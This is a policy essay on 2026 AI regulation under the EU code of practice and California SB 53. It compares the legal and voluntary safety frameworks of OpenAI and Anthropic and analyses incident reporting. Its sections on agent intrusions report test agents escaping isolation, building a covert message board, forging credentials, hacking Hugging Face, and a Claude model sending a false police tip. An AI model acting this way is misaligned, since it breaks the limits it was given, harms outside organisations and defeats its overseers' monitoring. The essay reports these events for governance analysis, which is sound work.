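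How a lab handles a difficult case is better evidence. For example, the AI Office could ask OpenAI how it responded when the three safety researchers it dismissed warned about the effect on open disagreement, then compare the answer with what employees say in confidence. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office now has a whistleblower tool, something the code's drafters had asked for.

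### How much the code adds to existing practice

The drafters based much of the code on what companies already did. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

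This makes it harder to argue that the code demands the impossible, but it does not show that the code was redundant. If five of more than a dozen companies have a given practice, most of the industry may still lack it, and a relevant passage may be vague. The study compared documents and did not assess whether companies complied. It also covers a draft that the experts later revised.

The code seems to add most where Stelling, Murray and colleagues found voluntary frameworks weak. It requires signatories to do open-ended testing, whereas most labs had promised almost nothing on unknown risks. It also requires signatories to define how much risk they will accept and to make somebody responsible for assurance, two areas where the labs had also scored poorly.

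The code's effect depends heavily on the phrase "state of the art", which it applies to frameworks, tests and methods of estimating risk. If one lab develops a better test, the others should eventually have to match it, so the standard can rise without new legislation. But the labs' own work largely defines the state of the art, so if they all test for something badly, a bad test may satisfy the code. Edelman described the same loop in employment law, where organizations helped shape the standard used to judge them.

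### Overreach and paperwork

The drafters argue that the code turns general duties into practices a regulator can check. In their statement on publication, they called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code's concrete standards would push companies towards measurably safer practices.

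Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. During the drafting, other companies complained about how much access outside evaluators would get, and asked for a simpler text with fewer required reports. The charge of overreach has some merit, because the code covers risk culture and forecasts of future models, which the Act does not mention. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but that choice is less free if the Commission still measures the company against the code.

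The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Paperwork that is reasonable for OpenAI could seriously burden a company whose model is far from the frontier. The drafters asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

Other critics think the code leaves too much to the companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Labs decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026),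 similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

The AI Office needs staff to read the labs' model reports, which are written by experts at some of the richest companies in the world. The drafters endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Forty specialists can do a lot, but the drafters thought many more were necessary.

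### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to correct problems. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw it. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August, with rules on how companies must give access to their models and how independent experts can take part. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

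Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If delaying a release would cost that company $50 million, the expected fine would exceed the cost of delay if the company put its chance of receiving the maximum fine above one in twelve. The European law can therefore change a commercial decision, provided that companies believe the Commission will enforce it.

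On 24 August, the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know how labs protected their models against theft by humans or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. These questions are about conduct, which is encouraging. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Companies must answer. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, which carries a fine if the company fails to respond.

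Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about this, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the European Commission also convened its Scientific Panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control and whether models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where these affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

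It is too early to tell whether those answers will describe real changes, but the Commission at least did not accept the first documents the companies offered.

Incident reporting has been less reassuring. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it filed no formal report about an earlier episode, revealed by outside researchers, that involved the software registry RubyGems. Euractiv noted in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that companies had to report the Hugging Face attack but may not have to report future incidents.

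On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

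### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a lab. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the interview in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Scannell thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

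An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources went a little further and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

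Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption more easily, but the official's fits the purpose of the law, since a hack harms a company just as much when the model behind it is unreleased. An odd consequence of the official's reading is that if two labs contained their experimental models equally badly, the Commission could act only against the one whose model escaped and caused harm in Europe. The duty would then work more like liability than like management-based regulation.

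On paper, the code closes this gap. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and to stop developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act. If the exemption covers internal testing, the companies' promises about that stage may be unenforceable. Although SB 53 is weak, it expressly covers internal use.

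## Separate legal and voluntary frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires companies to submit their existing safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document to comply with the law and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. SB 53 requires them to follow the legal document, so it matters a good deal which promises it contains.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

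In its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the binding text. Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now names as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU code. The switch moved OpenAI's legal duty away from the disputed wording. The timing is weak evidence of motive, though, because OpenAI also had to prepare for EU enforcement in August.

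### How the four documents compare

| Document | Risks | Thresholds and safeguards | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Tiers of capability and a general approach to safeguards | Changelog with reasons within 30 days |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage by AI; automated research | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Board approval |
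| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation; no specific safeguards by tier | Legal department oversees the process; changelog with reasons within 30 days |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Severe risks, including cyberattacks, but no loss-of-control assessment | "High" and "critical" levels; a "high" model needs safeguards before release | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |

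The legal documents cover more kinds of risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation when it announced its compliance framework, but included it in the list of risks published in July (Anthropic, 2026), probably because the EU code requires signatories to consider that risk.

The legal and voluntary frameworks differ partly because they define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines it as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold, which a cyberattack could easily meet while falling well short of Anthropic's.

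The voluntary documents are more specific about what happens at a threshold. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises that if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic says only that its compliance framework explains its approach to such measures. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and writes that its risk tiers come with no binding safeguards.

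The companies also differ in who controls the text. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

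At OpenAI, safety leaders, lawyers and other executives can propose changes to the legal document. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary receive material changes "for oversight", and the document does not mention a vote. OpenAI has 30 days to publish the changes, the same limit as in SB 53. Anthropic's voluntary policy is therefore harder to change than OpenAI's legal document.

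The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "high" or "critical" system without comparable safeguards, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of twelve companies' frameworks.

### What OpenAI must do at its highest cyber level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describe this level as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. The framework requires safeguards even at the lower "high" level, which is why the Midas Project could dispute the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

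The highest cyber level in the legal document is tier 3, which Astra very probably reaches. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

But OpenAI lists no safeguards for tier 3. It promises "appropriate" measures for every model. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until further measures reduce that risk to an acceptable level. It must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail.

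The legal document thus contains a rule against release, and California can enforce it. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so a prosecutor would more or less have to show that OpenAI itself considered the risk unacceptable or never assessed it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the EU code and SB 53, shows how OpenAI could have drafted this differently. It pairs its tiers with safeguards. If a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost, the developer would have to protect the weights against most malicious attackers before building it. The developer would also have to check customers' identities before giving them access to the most advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these sample safeguards may be inadequate, but an outsider could at least find out whether a company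 had checked identities. The EU code requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller text than the public one.

### The September 2026 complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to any major model since publishing the legal document in May. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September, and their system cards did not mention the tiers. If a court counted each release as one violation, the fines could reach $3 million.

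OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework. But as the Midas Project pointed out, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test environment in July. In its legal document, OpenAI had said it would assess this risk.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the legal document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

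One weakness in the complaint is that OpenAI never quite promised to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it had set none for manipulation. Nolan and Forlini also say the document commits OpenAI to different safeguards at each tier, which it does not. But OpenAI did write that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk and documents the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires it to publish. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the legal document, some result should be public.

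If, as OpenAI's reply suggests, the legal document only explains practices that follow the Preparedness Framework, staff may work from one document while the company answers to the state under another. This would be an example of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It could do harm because the two documents differ on loss of control.

### Whether the binding text is the weaker one

Gallagher thinks Anthropic wrote a legal document that would be easy to satisfy. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it, but would learn little from the finding.

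One innocent explanation for the separate frameworks is that a voluntary policy can go further than the law requires, because a company can include promises it is not sure it can keep. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between April and July 2026. It also used the policy to announce an experiment in which outside reviewers read its risk assessments and publish their criticism. A company that could be fined over such an experiment might never announce it. Zhu found that Anthropic had also moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework, which presumably gives them legal force.

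The two readings differ over safeguards that a company already has and intends to keep. A company that treats the legal document as a minimum can include these at little risk, whereas a company that mainly wants to limit its liability will leave them out. OpenAI ties safeguards to risk levels in its voluntary framework but not in its legal one. Anthropic's voluntary policy promises to keep its current weapons safeguards whatever its competitors do, and according to Gallagher, its compliance framework contains nothing equivalent. The charge seems largely right about safeguards, although it is wrong about the range of risks. Both companies may keep all their safeguards, but SB 53 would do little to stop them from dropping one.

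Outsiders can also follow the history of Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than that of its compliance framework. Anthropic keeps every major version of the policy online, often with the edits marked. Zhu reports that Anthropic has issued four versions of the compliance framework and withdrawn the first three, so readers can see the list of changes but cannot check it against the earlier versions.

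### The single frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to have kept one framework each and revised it. Zhu traced individual commitments across versions and recorded whether each became stronger or weaker. The figures below cover the revisions that took effect in 2026, with Anthropic's voluntary policy for comparison. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

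| Framework | New | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| xAI | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy (version 3.0) | 26 | 4 | 56 |

By Zhu's count, the frameworks of Meta and Google DeepMind, which have legal force, became stronger, while Anthropic loosened the document that the law did not cover. The count gives trivial and major changes the same weight, and Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding, with no second human coder. It is still some evidence that a company can put its main framework under the law without weakening it.

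xAI published no account of its June 2026 changes. If it treats this document as its SB 53 framework, the omission is hard to square with the duty to justify material changes. Explanations elsewhere were often incomplete. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, companies failed to identify 30% of material changes even in general terms, and another 34% appeared only as part of a broad class. Companies were also less likely to identify a weakened commitment clearly than a strengthened one.

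A company with one framework takes on more legal risk when it interprets a rule in its own favor. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, raising its score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done additional ones.

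In August 2025, xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that answered dishonestly more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that answered dishonestly 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company that gave the same excuse now could have to defend it in court.

### What strict commitments did inside Anthropic

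Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version, and he led the rewrite that became version 3.0 in February 2026. He defends that rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which gives him a reason to stress the faults of the older rules, so the points he makes in their favour deserve extra weight.

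His best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. The old policy required strong protection once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed new filters largely because of this requirement. The filters then had to work in Anthropic's products, run cheaply, and keep working whenever the systems around them changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and persuade partner companies to run the same filters.

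Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a very similar policy, because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Writing about the safeguards also helped. When Anthropic activated them in May 2025, it prepared a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought they met the standard. Staff had to collect information from across the company to write it, and Karnofsky says this gave them a much better view of their biggest weaknesses. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

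The effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal because the files are large. But Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it more broadly. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated employees. In May 2025, the month it activated the protections, Anthropic excluded such employees from the standard, arguing that the threats in question did not depend on insiders.

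Karnofsky also thinks that strict rules can pull safety staff away from their most important work, because those staff often do much of the compliance work. When people find a rule unreasonable, they may try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Anthropic had already met a small version of this problem when an early policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that teams were testing frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

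The most serious problem was that Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that its models were below the higher thresholds. If it had declared that a model crossed one, its policy would have required protections that it could not build in time, so it would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that because the judgements were becoming less clear-cut. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing this threshold was increasingly hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Despite its decision, it published a report on the model's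 sabotage risk.

### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this commitment as a promise to pause if necessary, and Anthropic removed it in version 3.0.

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that a pause might not serve as a warning, because there may be a long period in which a company can't show that a risk is low and no one can show that it is high. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated its weapons safeguards, despite a large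 randomised trial.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, point out in their analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old commitment always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic’s thresholds without equivalent protections.

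Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some models it uses only internally.

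Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a report will cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a commitment the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

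Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. They also argue that a company that blames competition for its retreat should push harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* did propose requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with power to act on the results.

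### What carries over to legal rules

All of Karnofsky's evidence concerns rules that Anthropic wrote for itself and that no government enforced. The benefit of writing things down probably carries over best to legal requirements, because a company must gather much the same information for SB 53's transparency reports and the EU's model reports. But that benefit depends on who writes the reports, since lawyers have reason to leave out the weak points that Anthropic's staff wanted to find.

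A legal framework can repeat the success with jailbreaks only if its text sets a specific target. Anthropic's engineers and sales staff cooperated because the company had committed to a demanding and specific standard. A legal duty could give them another reason to cooperate, but a promise of "appropriate" measures gives a busy team little reason to change its plans.

Legal frameworks would probably increase the pressure on companies to judge their models less capable, since a company that admitted crossing a threshold could face a fine as well as a delay. A law could relieve some of this pressure by imposing the same threshold and the same consequence on every competitor. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code does this, because both let companies choose their own thresholds.

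Karnofsky also doubts that strict voluntary commitments do much at a company that adopts them for show, because it will abandon them when they become burdensome. A legal duty could make the most difference at such a company, but SB 53 would not have stopped even Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped the commitment by publishing a justification.

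## The 2026 agent intrusions and the limits of incident reporting

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. California's incident-reporting rule had been in force for half a year, but it did not apply to these intrusions.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never planned to release.

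Agents that were stuck on the hardest tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They found flaws in shared internal software, which they used as a message board to help each other and as a route to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and broke in on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in did not improve their scores. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

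Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, blaming an autonomous agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and went public the next day.

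In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. Its full report of 26 August disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the shared software and crashed it. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the crash did not know the message board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

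### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025), and three of them clearly do not fit the hack.

The clauses on model weights and on loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model can therefore escape and spend days inside another company's servers without triggering either clause. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents' behavior matched parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the law's threshold.

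The remaining clause requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour probably would not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack a target program, not whether it will deceive OpenAI. The company also called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it hard to argue that the risk had not increased.

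Deception is the doubtful part. The agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted as genuine, but OpenAI mostly describes them breaking through controls and says little about them misleading its staff. A more aggressive regulator could have argued that forging credentials was deceptive enough. This argument would be weaker still for the intrusions at Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done.

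SB 53 requires developers to report a disaster, but a near miss only if the model was deceptive. The state's first annual summary of incidents may therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. California might have learned something from the labs' confidential summaries of internal-use risk, but these cover only the assessments a company chose to make.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

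Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the original. The text of the vetoed bill mostly supports him on incident reporting. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of these closely match the 2026 intrusions: a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Developers would have had to report such incidents even if nobody was hurt, and the duty had no exception for testing.

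OpenAI could still have disputed the word "increases". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued that the incident revealed a risk of such harm without adding to it, though that would have been awkward to argue about agents that had just harvested credentials from another company's servers.

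The bill required developers to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. An earlier report would have been more useful. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in, but someone would then have had to work out what the alert meant.

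It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill prohibited using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". Its cybersecurity clause mainly protected models from attackers. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but OpenAI's staff considered stopping the test in June and decided not to. The annual outside audits might have helped more if an auditor had asked how OpenAI monitored its tests.

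In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). A kill switch is worth having, but it only works if the people on call recognise when to use it.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so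 that models could not get around a lab's internal controls.

This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the events that led to it. The agents set up a message board, took over part of OpenAI's network and read 956 of its stored credentials and other secrets, but none of this compromised anyone else's secrets. A regulator would most want to hear about these events, because it would still have time to act on them.

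The request also reversed OpenAI's position from 2025, when it lobbied against the bill. In a letter to Newsom, it warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that made it much harder to build housing, and asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicate rules. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, suspects that stricter rules would now suit OpenAI. He said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established labs, but that the protections might still be necessary.

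The worry about start-ups seems overstated as long as SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. The new duties would probably matter more to OpenAI's large competitors. OpenAI had just begun to require monitoring of all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. A law requiring this would add little to its costs and would stop rivals from saving money by skipping the monitoring. Anthropic had defended SB 53 on much the same grounds.

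A lab's support for a rule means more when the rule would subject the lab to checks it does not control. In September, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Depending on the details, those bills could restore some of the outside scrutiny that legislators removed from SB 53.

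### Anthropic's intrusions and the false police tip

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic considered these incidents narrower than OpenAI's. Each involved a single copy of Claude, and some copies tried to stop. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked.

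On 9 October, Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

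In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

SB 53 clearly did not require Anthropic to report the tip. SB 1047 probably would not have either, because a false tip hardly raises the risk of mass casualties. OpenAI's proposed definition also would not cover it. There are good reasons not to make companies report every stray message to the state. Still, the delay is more worrying than the tip, because if Anthropic needed two months to notice this, it might have been just as slow to notice something worse on another website.

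### What the labs' own processes missed

Both companies disclosed more than California required, which does not fit the idea that labs do only what the law demands. OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI's reputation would have suffered much more if it had stayed silent and investigators had later traced the agents to it. The risk of being found out is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's October disclosure, since a tip in a police spam folder might never have become public.

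The labs' internal processes did less well. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

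OpenAI left some safeguards off so that it could measure everything the models could do, but this does not explain why nobody was monitoring their reasoning. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. The warnings in May and June support him, though the attack is easier to call foreseeable in hindsight.

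In May, OpenAI promised in its legally required framework to assess loss of control. That same month, one of its teams saw agents getting around their restrictions, but the observation did not reach the people who could have acted on it. This may be decoupling, or it may be the ordinary failure of a large company to pass information along. Either way, having to write a framework had not given OpenAI the capacity to respond.

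The hack changed OpenAI's practices. The company paused part of its training, delayed the release of its Astra model, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule is more specific than almost anything in OpenAI's legal framework, but SB 53 will not require OpenAI to keep it unless the company adds it to that framework.

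## Financial controls after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

For about twenty years, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required publicly traded American companies to describe the internal controls behind their accounts, test them, and publish any serious flaw. Most large companies must also have an outside auditor check the controls, which SB 53 does not require of AI labs. Many small companies are exempt from that audit, so researchers can compare companies with and without it.

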